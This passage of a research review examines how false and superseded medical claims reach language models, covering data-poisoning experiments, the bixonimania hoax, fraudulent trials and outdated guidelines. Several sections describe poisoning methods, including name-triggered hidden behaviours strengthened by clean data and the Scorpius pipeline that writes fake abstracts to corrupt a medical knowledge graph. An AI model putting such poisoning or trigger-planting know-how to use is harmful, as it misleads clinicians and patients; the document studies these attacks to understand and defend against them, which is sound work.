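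The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text that included 100 passages from these posts, 1.76% of the total. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They ran each kind of training three times and gave every resulting model 12 requests for summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts claimed that police had arrested people for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for corrected posts and 1 of 36 for neutral text. Among the three runs on false posts, the number of answers with this claim ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12.

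Only 7 of those 15 answers included the planted number, 183. A search for it would have missed the other 8, some of which gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests.

In another experiment, which varied the count and the wording separately, models could learn the arrest story without the inflated count, and vice versa. When passages described "arrests for arson", models repeated the arrest story in 7 of 12 answers if the passages gave the correct count of 24, and in 8 of 12 if they gave the inflated count of 183. When passages gave 183 but referred to charges, models never repeated the arrest story, but they repeated the number in 5 of 12 answers.

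Models can also keep making errors after they mostly stop repeating the exact false number. When the researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberate fires, models trained on the false posts said 183 in 22 of 48 replies about a quarter of the way through training, but in only 3 of 48 at the end. The researchers also checked whether the number in each reply was above 50 and whether it was above 100, which gave 96 results. The true count is below both thresholds. By the end, 15 of the 22 early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is still above both, and the number of wrong results had risen from 78 to 86. The false posts caused only some of these errors, since models trained on neutral text finished with 68 wrong results. Models trained on corrected posts finished with 48.

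Similarly, a model might lose the exact figure for a false drug dose but still treat doses of that size as normal.

### What truthful correction did not repair

Further training on unrelated text did not remove the false capitals. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu continued training on statements that did not mention the affected countries, and the number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

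Training on the true statements restored the model's direct answers, but in one case it made its decisions in the game much worse. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on data in which they had replaced every true statement about certain capitals with a false one, then trained it on the true statements. Afterwards, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, depending on the run, but picked it only 10.8% of the time in the game, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. A control model with no false training scored 88.4% in the game after the same correction.

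After the correction, the model picked the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so the false belief had largely gone. But the model had lost the ability to answer the game's questions. It answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others. Before the correction, it had won between 81% and 94% of its games, so the damage came from the correction and not directly from the false statements. The control went through an identical correction without this collapse, which suggests that the earlier false training made the model vulnerable. The researchers have not identified the mechanism.

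This result comes from three runs of one small model, each with a different set of countries, so it may not be typical. In another experiment, the researchers kept the true statements and added false ones beside them, and correction lowered game accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%. Correcting Llama and Gemma impaired decisions even in models that had not been trained on false statements, so those tests cannot show whether such training mattered.

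Even in the milder experiment, the corrected models still differed from controls that had received the same correction. When told to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the controls.

### How the dose depends on competing text

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied the fraction of training texts that contained falsehoods. They further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 well-known facts. Some texts gave the true answer, for example that the inability to sleep is called insomnia, and others gave a plausible false one, such as narcolepsy.

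When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and to above 55%, with a peak of about 64%, when 90% or more were. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% upwards, which does not match these detailed results.) At every level, roughly 30% of answers matched neither option. Among the rest, the false answer made up about 10%, 43% and 86%, which is close to what an ideal predictor would produce.

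Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model followed the same pattern. Its further training included 465 true statements about each target country. With 100 false statements added, or 18% of the total, the false capital had an average preference score of 0.17, where 0.5 means the two capitals are equally likely. With 1,000 false statements, or 68%, the score was 0.61. The score compares only two candidates, so it is not quite a probability. The ranking of the two capitals changed much more sharply than the score. The false capital ranked higher in 54.5% of cases when 52% of the statements were false, and in every case at 68%.

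All these models had already learned the correct facts in pretraining, but this protected them surprisingly little. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, familiar, concrete facts even shifted more than specialised ones. Recent training text seems to influence models more than older text, so the fraction of false text in the latest batch of data may be what matters. A company that regularly updates a model on new web pages could therefore be more exposed than the size of its original corpus suggests.

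In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on Chinese medical exam questions and tried to make it worse at questions about fever. Adding 125 fever questions with wrong answers to 2,000 correct examples on other subjects left accuracy on fever unchanged at 79.8%. When they instead mixed 1,300 correct examples with 125 false ones that gave reasons for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 71.6%.

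Including 400 correct fever examples among the 1,300 offset some of the harm, and accuracy was 75.4%. Doubling the correct examples on other subjects to 2,600 brought accuracy back to 78.7%, so a fixed number of false examples was not enough to keep it down, unlike in the 250-document experiment. This also complicates the comparison between bare wrong answers and explained ones, because the bare answers were mixed with 2,000 correct examples instead of 1,300 and may have failed partly for that reason. The test had only 183 fever questions, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

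Adding clean text to training data can strengthen the effect of planted text. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to reply only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never replied in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it replied in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Without the ordinary lists, even 20 times as many of Michael's lists produced German in at most 4% of replies.

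Their explanation is that, in the planted lists alone, the name and the task always appear together, and training attributes the German to the task. The ordinary lists show the same task without the name or the German, which leaves the name as the distinguishing feature. In a simple regression model, the share L of the behaviour that a prompt with the name brings out is:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + k/P + k/(a + qC))

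P and C are the numbers of planted and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones. The constants a and k reflect how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. The researchers use illustrative values of a = 50 and k = 1,500. With these values and q = 1, L is 0.03 for 5,000 planted examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples are added.

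The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names, so it should not strengthen a false belief that has no trigger. They fine-tuned only small models, and planted habits and personas rather than false facts. If a false claim about a drug always appeared with a distinctive phrase, it might behave the same way, because correct text about the drug without the phrase would help a model learn the phrase as a trigger.

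The number of false documents needed to plant an ordinary false belief therefore depends heavily on how many documents answer the same question correctly. 250 false documents would probably have little effect against thousands of correct ones about a common drug, but they could outnumber the correct ones about a rare drug interaction. None of these teams varied the amount of true medical text during pretraining, so this is an extrapolation from smaller experiments. If it holds, a model is more likely to learn a consensus error than almost any planted falsehood, because very few documents contradict the error while the profession believes it.

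## Invented and fabricated research accepted as genuine

Most of the false facts that researchers planted in those experiments contradicted something that already appeared many times in the models' training data. A falsehood spreads more easily when it is new and looks like research, because nothing contradicts it and readers trust the format. In 2024 a Swedish team invented an eye disease to see whether chatbots would repeat it. Chatbots did, and so did a medical journal. Fraudulent clinical trials have even shaped the guidelines that doctors follow.

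### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the internet ends up in a chatbot's answers. She and her team invented *bixonimania*, a pink discolouration of the eyelids supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In spring 2024 they published two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post manuscripts before peer review. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that she also made up a university for the lead author, because universities rank highly as sources.

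Anyone who read the papers could have seen that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means "lying loser", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". A dermatologist would also have noticed that some participants have skin types Q to Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI, and that the "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles and are also invented.

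In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said it was caused by too much blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström gave chatbots only the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned long hours at a screen.

Osmanovic Thunström presents the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, but the earliest answers probably came from web searches. The chatbots were describing the disease within about six weeks of the first blog post, which appeared in mid-March. Developers usually need months to train and release a new model, whereas Copilot can search the web while it answers. Later answers may have come from training, but the published accounts do not show which ones did.

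Chatbots can also describe a disease they have never read about. In *Multi model assurance analysis*, researchers put made-up details into clinical prompts, and the models often accepted or elaborated on them. The best performer, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of cases, and in 23% when the researchers changed the prompt to discourage it. Osmanovic Thunström's team could have measured this effect by asking about an equally odd disease name that nobody had published. Gemini's mention of blue light suggests that the planted pages contributed, unless the question had already mentioned blue light.

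The hoax needed very little text because nobody else had used the word "bixonimania". Until someone exposed the hoax, the contamination fraction for the word was close to 100%, as it was for the trigger phrase in the 250-document experiment. The lack of other text also made the falsehood unusually easy to correct. *Nature* reported the hoax on 7 April 2026, other outlets followed, and several chatbots soon began to answer correctly.

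### The journal article that cited it

In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 Indian patients with dark circles under their eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). The study described bixonimania as "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second fake paper. The claim fitted the study's own results, which may have made it easier to accept. Patients with mild darkening reported an average of 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe darkening reported 6.6, although only 11 patients were in the severe group.

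*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, one to a fictitious disease, and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. It does not name the disease. The preprint server withdrew the paper for fabricated content on 10 April, 23 months after posting it, and now lists it as *Withdrawn* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024).

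Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal article made bixonimania more credible to language models. This is plausible, since developers may favour peer-reviewed text, but she offers no comparison of answers from before and after it was published. The chatbots had already been repeating the claim for seven months when the article appeared.

She sees the citation as part of a wider habit of citing papers without reading them. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of open-access medical papers that flagged thousands of references as probable fabrications, including 18 of the 30 in one paper on urinary surgery. Language models probably produced many of them, since an estimated 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. This can happen without any intent to deceive. A model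 invents a plausible title, an author fails to check it, and the reference enters the literature that developers will use to train later models.

### False advice in hospital notes

Models and hurried readers both treat preprints and hospital notes as authoritative. In a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested how models respond to false claims in different kinds of text. They put the falsehoods in the prompts rather than in training data, so the study measures whether a model detects an error in its prompt.

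*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes three sources for the falsehoods. Two doctors added one piece of false advice to each of a set of real discharge notes, the summaries hospitals write when patients go home. Doctors also selected 140 health myths from online forums and wrote short clinical scenarios (300, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*). The basic prompt asked the model to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated. Other versions presented the same content with one of ten faulty arguments, such as an appeal to authority.

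HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports that models accepted a false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 basic prompts (31.7%). The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for online myths. One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models treated this as ordinary advice, although a patient who follows it instead of going to an emergency department could die.

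Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that the wording of a claim affects these models more than whether it is correct. The difference between 46.1% and 8.9% is weak evidence for this, because the two formats contained different claims. Forum myths, such as rectal garlic treatments, are often notorious, and the models were probably trained on many articles that debunk them. The advice in the notes was new, and each piece was a single line in a long, otherwise accurate document. A fairer test would put the same claim in both formats.

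The ten faulty arguments come closer to such a test, because the researchers varied the argument while keeping the claim the same. An appeal to authority made models accept more falsehoods overall. An appeal to popularity lowered acceptance to 11.9%, perhaps because models have learned to associate "everyone knows" with rumours. Neither effect was uniform, and an appeal to authority made no material difference to acceptance of the forum myths.

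Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, but not reliably. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. One model appeared to accept almost none because it refused to answer in the required format. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts the number of models at 20, although Mount Sinai's announcement mentions nine. Dennstädt notes in *Medical False Statements* that they included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma. These are all well behind the best models now in use, so current rates may be much lower.

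### One abstract among 3.8 million

Medical papers are a source for *knowledge graphs* as well as chatbots. A knowledge graph is a database of entities, such as drugs, diseases and genes, and the relationships between them. To build one, researchers use software to extract statements such as "drug X treats disease Y" from millions of abstracts. They then search the graph for links that nobody has reported yet, including new uses for existing drugs.

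In *A Survey of Threats to Research Literature-dependent Medical AI Solutions*, Saini and Saxena (2023) warned that fraudulent papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, could corrupt medical AI tools that rely on research literature, but conceded that the extent of the damage is hard to measure. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested how much harm a single fake abstract could do. They built a graph from 3,818,528 papers, covering 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes, and tried to make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease.

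Their first test added one false link directly to the graph. To rank drugs for a disease, the software gives every drug, disease and type of link a list of numbers. In one of the three methods they used, DistMult, the score for a possible link is:

score = d₁r₁s₁ + d₂r₂s₂ + d₃r₃s₃ + …

Here d, r and s are the lists for the drug, the type of link and the disease. Training adjusts the numbers in these lists until the links in the graph score highly. If a drug has only a few links, those few determine its numbers, so one more can change them a great deal. Across the three methods, one false link raised the share of drugs ranking in the top ten for the target disease from 1.9% to 64.3%.

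An attacker who can only publish text must also get the software to extract the false link from it. Yang and colleagues took real abstracts and replaced the drug and disease names with a pair that had no link in the graph. At least 30% of these crude fakes produced the false link. When the team randomly replaced 60% of the words, which would defeat a plagiarism check, at least 20% still produced it.

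They then built a system called Scorpius, which looks for a missing link that would raise the drug's ranking without attracting attention. This need not be the obvious link between the drug and the disease. ChatGPT writes an abstract that implies the link, and a second model, BioBART, rewrites it. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, one such abstract was enough to move the pair from the top 1,000 into the top ten.

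This success is consistent with the training experiments in which false statements competed with true ones. Scientists rarely publish a paper to report that a drug is unrelated to a disease, so almost none of the 3.8 million abstracts addressed the false link. Rare and new drugs were the most vulnerable, as one would expect if vulnerability depends on the amount of competing text.

Yang and colleagues greatly reduced the effect with a strict filter that discarded suspicious links. A filter based on GPT-4 did badly, letting through 78.2% of the fake abstracts at its strict setting. Graphs made from preprints were easier to corrupt than graphs of the same size made from peer-reviewed articles, and larger and more varied graphs were harder to corrupt.

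Yang and colleagues never published their fake abstracts, so the experiment does not show whether a journal or preprint server would have accepted them. They argue that people could not easily detect the fakes, citing the text's greater predictability to a language model compared with ChatGPT's text. Predictability measures fluency, and a specialist might still find the content absurd. A drug's high ranking is also only a suggestion for research, and laboratory work would normally come before any patient received it.

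### Fraudulent trials in treatment guidelines

Clinical trials influence treatment much more directly. Guideline committees rely on published results and seldom see the patient records behind them, so convincing fabricated results can shape official advice.

Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, published dozens of trials of hydroxyethyl starch, a fluid doctors used to replace lost blood volume, and reported that it was safe. In 2011, journal editors announced that they were retracting nearly 90 of his papers because the research lacked ethical approval. An inquiry later found false data in some of them. British consensus guidelines on fluids for surgical patients had cited Boldt's work and were revised after the retractions.

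Zarychanski and colleagues (2013), in *Association of Hydroxyethyl Starch Administration With Mortality and Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 38 trials that compared starch with other fluids in critically ill patients. A meta-analysis of this kind averages the trials' risk ratios (RR), giving more weight to the more precise ones:

log(pooled RR) = Σ wᵢ log(RRᵢ) ÷ Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is 1 divided by the variance of trial i's result. A ratio above 1 means more deaths with starch. With seven of Boldt's trials included, the pooled ratio was 1.07 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.14), which many doctors would have called inconclusive. Without them it was 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17), and starch also raised the risk of needing dialysis by 32%. The reviewers excluded the seven trials because of Boldt's record, although nobody had shown that each was false.

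The estimate moved only slightly because the seven trials had just 590 of the 10,880 patients. Two large trials published in 2012 supplied about 7,800. Before then, Boldt's small studies made up far more of the evidence, and removing them would have changed the estimate more.

Don Poldermans, a Dutch cardiologist, led the DECREASE trials of beta blockers, drugs that slow the heart. The first, published in 1999, tested one of these drugs in patients at high risk of heart trouble, who began taking it before surgery on their blood vessels. Among those who received it, 3.4% died of heart problems or had a heart attack, compared with 34% of the others. Poldermans later chaired the committee that wrote the 2009 European guidelines, which recommended beta blockers before many operations. His hospital dismissed him in November 2011 after an investigation found fictitious data and missing patient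 consent in his research. He apologised but denied acting deliberately.

*Meta-analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of β-blockade* (Bouri et al., 2014) left out the DECREASE trials and pooled the remaining nine. Within 30 days of surgery, 162 of 5,264 patients who started a beta blocker had died, compared with 129 of 5,265 who received a placebo. The pooled risk of death was 27% higher with beta blockers, or roughly six extra deaths per 1,000 patients, so the guidelines had been wrong about survival. They had been right that the drugs prevent heart attacks, which fell by 27%, but strokes rose by 73%.

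One trial, POISE, accounted for 226 of those 291 deaths. Its critics argue that it used too high a dose and started treatment too close to surgery, so a lower dose started earlier might still be safe. But a 2014 review for American cardiology societies by Wijeysundera and colleagues found a lower risk of death with treatment in the DECREASE trials (risk ratio 0.42, with a wide margin of error) and a higher risk in the others (1.30). European cardiologists replaced the guidelines in August 2014, almost three years after Poldermans lost his job.

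### When a planted falsehood becomes a consensus error

Bixonimania was a planted falsehood in the strict sense, because its inventors put it online for language models to find. Boldt and Poldermans wrote for doctors, long before anyone trained a chatbot on their papers. Fraud like theirs belongs to a mixed category because it starts with a dishonest or unreliable source, but most of the people who repeat it are honest, and they write most of the text that a model later learns it from.

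Honest experts can repeat a planted falsehood without making it a consensus error. Three dermatologists repeated the bixonimania claim in one sentence in November 2024, when hardly anyone in their profession had heard of it. Publication alone is even weaker evidence of consensus. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was in his abdomen. The author had taken the case from a 2015 April Fools' joke. The journal retracted the report, and no other paper had cited it.

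Another answer is that a planted falsehood becomes a consensus error when belief in it no longer depends on the fake source. The test is what support remains once that source is removed. Bixonimania fails because nothing remains. Belief in starch largely passes, because other researchers had also reported that it was safe and doctors had physiological reasons to prefer it. The claim that beta blockers save lives in surgery fails because the remaining trials point to more deaths. On this test it was never a consensus error, although for five years doctors across Europe had official advice to act on it.

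The test gives this odd result because a belief can depend on its source for its evidence, its spread, or both. The evidence for beta blockers depended on the DECREASE trials until the end, but the belief could eventually spread without them. A lecturer in 2010 could teach the recommendation by citing the European guidelines and never open one of Poldermans's papers.

A better dividing line is when bodies that doctors treat as authorities adopt the claim. From then on, anyone who checks the claim against a guideline will find that the two agree. No such body adopted bixonimania. The claim about beta blockers had been adopted by 2009, two years before the investigation, and would have passed such a check until 2014. How much a claim depends on its source still matters after adoption, because it determines how much a retraction can undo. Deleting every DECREASE paper from a training set would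 remove the fraudulent data but leave the lecture notes, exam answers and review articles that repeated the advice.

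## What language models do with superseded medical advice

When a medical society replaces its advice, the old version stays in the textbooks, papers and websites that language models learn from. Researchers have tested what models do with the old advice by asking about the old kidney and lung formulas, setting exam questions on guidelines that have changed, and giving models the new text and asking them to apply it. The results vary a good deal with the method.

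### The old kidney and lung formulas

Between May and August 2023, a research team asked four chatbots nine questions about race and medicine. The chatbots were OpenAI's ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Bard, and Anthropic's Claude. Four doctors based the questions on discredited formulas and false beliefs that earlier research had found among medical trainees. The team asked each question five times, and two doctors checked every answer.

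All four chatbots gave some race-based answers about kidneys and lungs. The team's question about how to calculate eGFR did not mention race, but ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race in the calculation, and some of their answers repeated the failed explanation about muscle. The chatbots brought up race in answers about lung capacity only if the question specified a Black man or woman. In one of those answers, GPT-4 said that normal values were 10% to 15% lower for Black people. All four chatbots also described nonexistent racial differences in skin thickness, but they correctly rejected the claim that white people have larger brains.

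Five attempts can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. A chatbot that gives a race-based answer one time in five has a 33% chance of giving none in five attempts (0.8⁵).

GPT-4 had little chance to learn the new formulas, because most of its training text ended in September 2021. The kidney task force reported that same month, and the American Thoracic Society didn't recommend race-neutral lung equations until April 2023, a month before the tests began. But kidney researchers had already published evidence against the muscle explanation in 2008.

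Google researchers later included the same nine questions in a much larger evaluation of Med-PaLM 2, a model for answering medical questions. *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialists in health equity found bias in 12.6% of the model's answers to questions designed to provoke bias, and in 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions. On one mixed set of questions, doctors found bias in 7.8% of answers, while the equity specialists found it in 22.0%.

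Newer versions of a model can also answer some questions worse than older versions did. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, a 2025 paper on general medical safety, found that 21.5% of the responses that were appropriate with GPT-3.5 were inappropriate in updated models.

### A race coefficient recovered from the answers

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured how much a patient's race changes a chatbot's estimates, which its explanation of a formula does not show. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes and creatinine levels, described each one as Black or white, and asked three models for the patient's eGFR. They then fitted an equation of the same form as the 2009 CKD-EPI equation to the replies. The equation's race term shows how much each model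 raised its estimates for Black patients.

| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Average eGFR |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 97.4 |
| 2021 equation | none | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 111.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 108.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 96.2 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the 2009 coefficient. Claude's multiplier was larger and closer to the 1.212 in the older MDRD equation, though one number is not enough to tell which formula the model learned from. Claude's multiplier would turn a GFR of 18 into 22, moving a patient above the threshold for the transplant list. The age of the training text is a poor explanation, because this version of Claude dates from October 2024, three years after the task force reported. More likely, two decades of papers using the coefficient still outnumbered the papers that rejected it. Gemini, a model from the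 same period, nearly avoided the problem.

None of the models was simply applying an old equation. GPT-4's estimates averaged 19 points above the 2021 equation's, an error that also affected white patients, and its replies clustered around certain values. The prompt allowed only a number in reply, so the models could not write out a calculation. If they could have, they might have used either the 2021 equation or the 2009 one.

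GPT-4's estimates of lung function did not match its 2023 answers. It had said that normal values were 10% to 15% lower for Black people, a difference of at least 0.45 litres for a man with a forced vital capacity of 4.5 litres. In Han and colleagues' test, its estimates were only 0.013 litres lower for Black men and 0.162 litres lower for Black women. A model can evidently state a rule but barely apply it in its estimates, so testing what it states is not a reliable way to predict what it will estimate, or vice versa.

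All three models date from 2023 or 2024, so current assistants may behave differently. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), an audit published in November, covers GPT, Claude, Gemini and three other model families, but it examines pain treatment rather than the old formulas.

### Reviews that changed their verdict

Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, often reviews a question again when new trials appear. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collected 16,501 of its reviews from 2000 to January 2024. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once, and for 512 of them it had changed its verdict between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The study asked eight models for the verdict on each of these questions, without giving them any documents.

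The models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of cases. Random guessing among three verdicts would give the outdated one about a third of the time, so these rates are less bad than they sound. The score also penalises caution, because 237 of the outdated verdicts were "not enough information". A model that always gave that answer would be scored as outdated 46% of the time, whatever it knew. Six of the eight models agreed better with the old verdicts than with the new ones on a combined measure of accuracy, but most of the differences were small.

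In 2014, a Cochrane review concluded that probiotics prevent severe necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in premature babies, and that doctors should change their practice. The 2023 update found the evidence less certain and called for large, high-quality trials. One model, Mistral 24B, answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review.

Vladika and colleagues also searched the public corpus behind the open model OLMo 2 for the title of every review. Older reviews tended to appear more often because other writers had had more time to cite and discuss them. The contamination fraction is therefore high when a new verdict first appears. Consistent with this, the models' average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. Their training data ran into 2023, so a lack of recent text cannot explain the whole decline, though the newer questions may also have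 been harder.

### Exam questions from successive guidelines

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test that better separates outdated knowledge from guessing. They traced how each organisation's guidelines on a subject changed between versions and used a language model to turn the changes into 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question names the guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible treatments or tests that match neither version, and "I don't know".

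| Model | Current | Outdated | Neither version | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| MedGemma 4B | 60.1% | 25.0% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 3.6% |

(The remaining replies did not give a valid option.)

On average, GPT-5 chose the outdated option about ten times as often as it chose either of the other two wrong options. If it had guessed whenever it did not know the answer, it would have chosen all three about equally often. Some of the difference may arise because a real committee's old advice is more convincing than an invented alternative, but much of it probably comes from old guidelines the model had learned. GPT-4o looks much weaker than GPT-5 in the table, mainly because it so often said it did not know. When its answer matched either the old or the current advice, it matched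 the old advice 14% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-5.

The researchers then changed the year in each question so that the older recommendation became the right answer. One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index of 24.2, a large waist, high blood sugar and a fatty liver. Under the Korean obesity society's 2022 guideline, she is not obese because her index is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, her waist measurement also counts, and she has clinical obesity. Across the models tested, accuracy on past guidelines was 25% to 54% of accuracy on current ones.

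For most patients, this pattern is safer than the reverse. A model that always gave the current recommendation would score zero on the questions about the past but would do no harm to someone asking about treatment today. It would mislead a doctor trying to work out why a colleague chose a treatment in 2015, or a lawyer checking whether that choice met the standards of the time.

Guan and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify when the advice had changed. For each year from 2000 to 2026, they asked each model whether it agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at the right time in 3.6% of cases, and 78.2% of its response patterns were inconsistent. These percentages imply a sample of only 55 cases. The test is also strict, because each case combines 54 answers. A model that was right 98% of the time would get all 54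 right in only about a third of cases.

Searching the medical literature helped only somewhat, and not with every search system. With one set of search tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on past ones. (The starting figure for current guidelines differs from the one in the table, so only the changes are comparable.) With another system, its accuracy on current guidelines fell by about three points. In one failure, the model found the right guideline but still answered wrongly. The researchers attribute this to conflicting documents from the same search.

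### Models that have the new text

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model does better when given the right document, using 1,709 revisions from 308 guideline updates. They gave each model the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the updated guideline, with the years of both, and asked it to write the new recommendation.

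GPT-5 graded the answers on three points. An answer "recognised" the revision if it reflected the direction of the change, and it was "clinically correct" if it was consistent with the new guidance. It "fully applied" the revision if it included every clinically important part, such as the dose, the threshold, the eligible patients and the strength of the recommendation. The table shows five of the 14 models.

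| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model in the study, missed part of the revision in about 22% of cases, but its answer was clinically wrong in only about 8%. An answer can leave out how strongly a committee recommends a drug and still lead to the right prescription. Two surgeons checked 300 answers, a sample that overrepresented certain kinds of revision, and judged that 144 had not fully applied the change and that 61 of those were clinically incorrect. The surgeons accepted 52.0% of the answers as complete, while GPT-5 accepted 57.3%.

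GPT-5 also extracted and verified the revisions that it later used to grade the models, so if it misread a guideline, the error could affect both stages. The surgeons' results make it unlikely that such errors explain the whole gap between recognising a revision and applying it.

Models rarely repeated the old advice. Qwen3-4B, which Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, included outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, although 41.5% were incomplete. Most of the failures must therefore have been omissions or other errors. When they told the model to prioritize the new evidence, outdated content fell to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers hardly changed (59.3%).

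### Replacing advice and removing it

The results also differed by type of revision. Qwen3-4B fully applied 72.0% of removals, in which a guideline withdraws advice without replacing it. It fully applied only 41.1% of replacements, although it recognised 94.5% of them.

A plausible reason is that a removal mainly requires a model to stop recommending something, while a replacement also requires it to state the new advice, along with any doses, conditions and exceptions. The model could omit any of these. If it gets each part right 72% of the time, independently of the others, it will get two parts right 52% of the time and three parts right 37% of the time. The data offer some support, since the odds of a complete answer roughly halved when the new recommendation was one standard deviation longer.

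The evidence for a real difference between replacements and removals is weak. All the results come from one small model, and there were only 73 replacements and 75 removals. The test across all 12 types of revision was not statistically significant (P = 0.068). Of the 66 possible comparisons between pairs of types, only the one between replacements and removals remained significant after correction for multiple testing (q = 0.016). After adjustment for length and other features, replacements still did worse than additions, but that difference was not significant after correction (q = 0.070).

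The data also do not show that old advice is especially likely to persist when a revision replaces it. Outdated content was significantly more common when a revision changed the strength of a recommendation, the patients it covered or how to carry out a procedure than when it added advice. Much of the old wording remains valid in such cases, which may make the outdated part easier to miss.

A model that had learned only that race was removed from the kidney equation, and not that a refitted equation had replaced the old one, might use the 2009 version without its race coefficient. This is less accurate for Black patients than the 2021 equation. For the 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6, it gives 18.6, whereas the 2021 equation gives 19.7.

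Removals of medical advice could be harder than replacements for a model that answers from memory. When a committee replaces one drug with another, later papers discuss the new drug and gradually add text that competes with the old advice. When it withdraws advice without suggesting an alternative, there may be little new text beyond the announcement, and the old documents will continue to dominate the training data. This is an inference from how training works. Zeng and colleagues' comparison does not test it, because their models had the new evidence in the prompt.

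### Outdated advice and harmful beliefs

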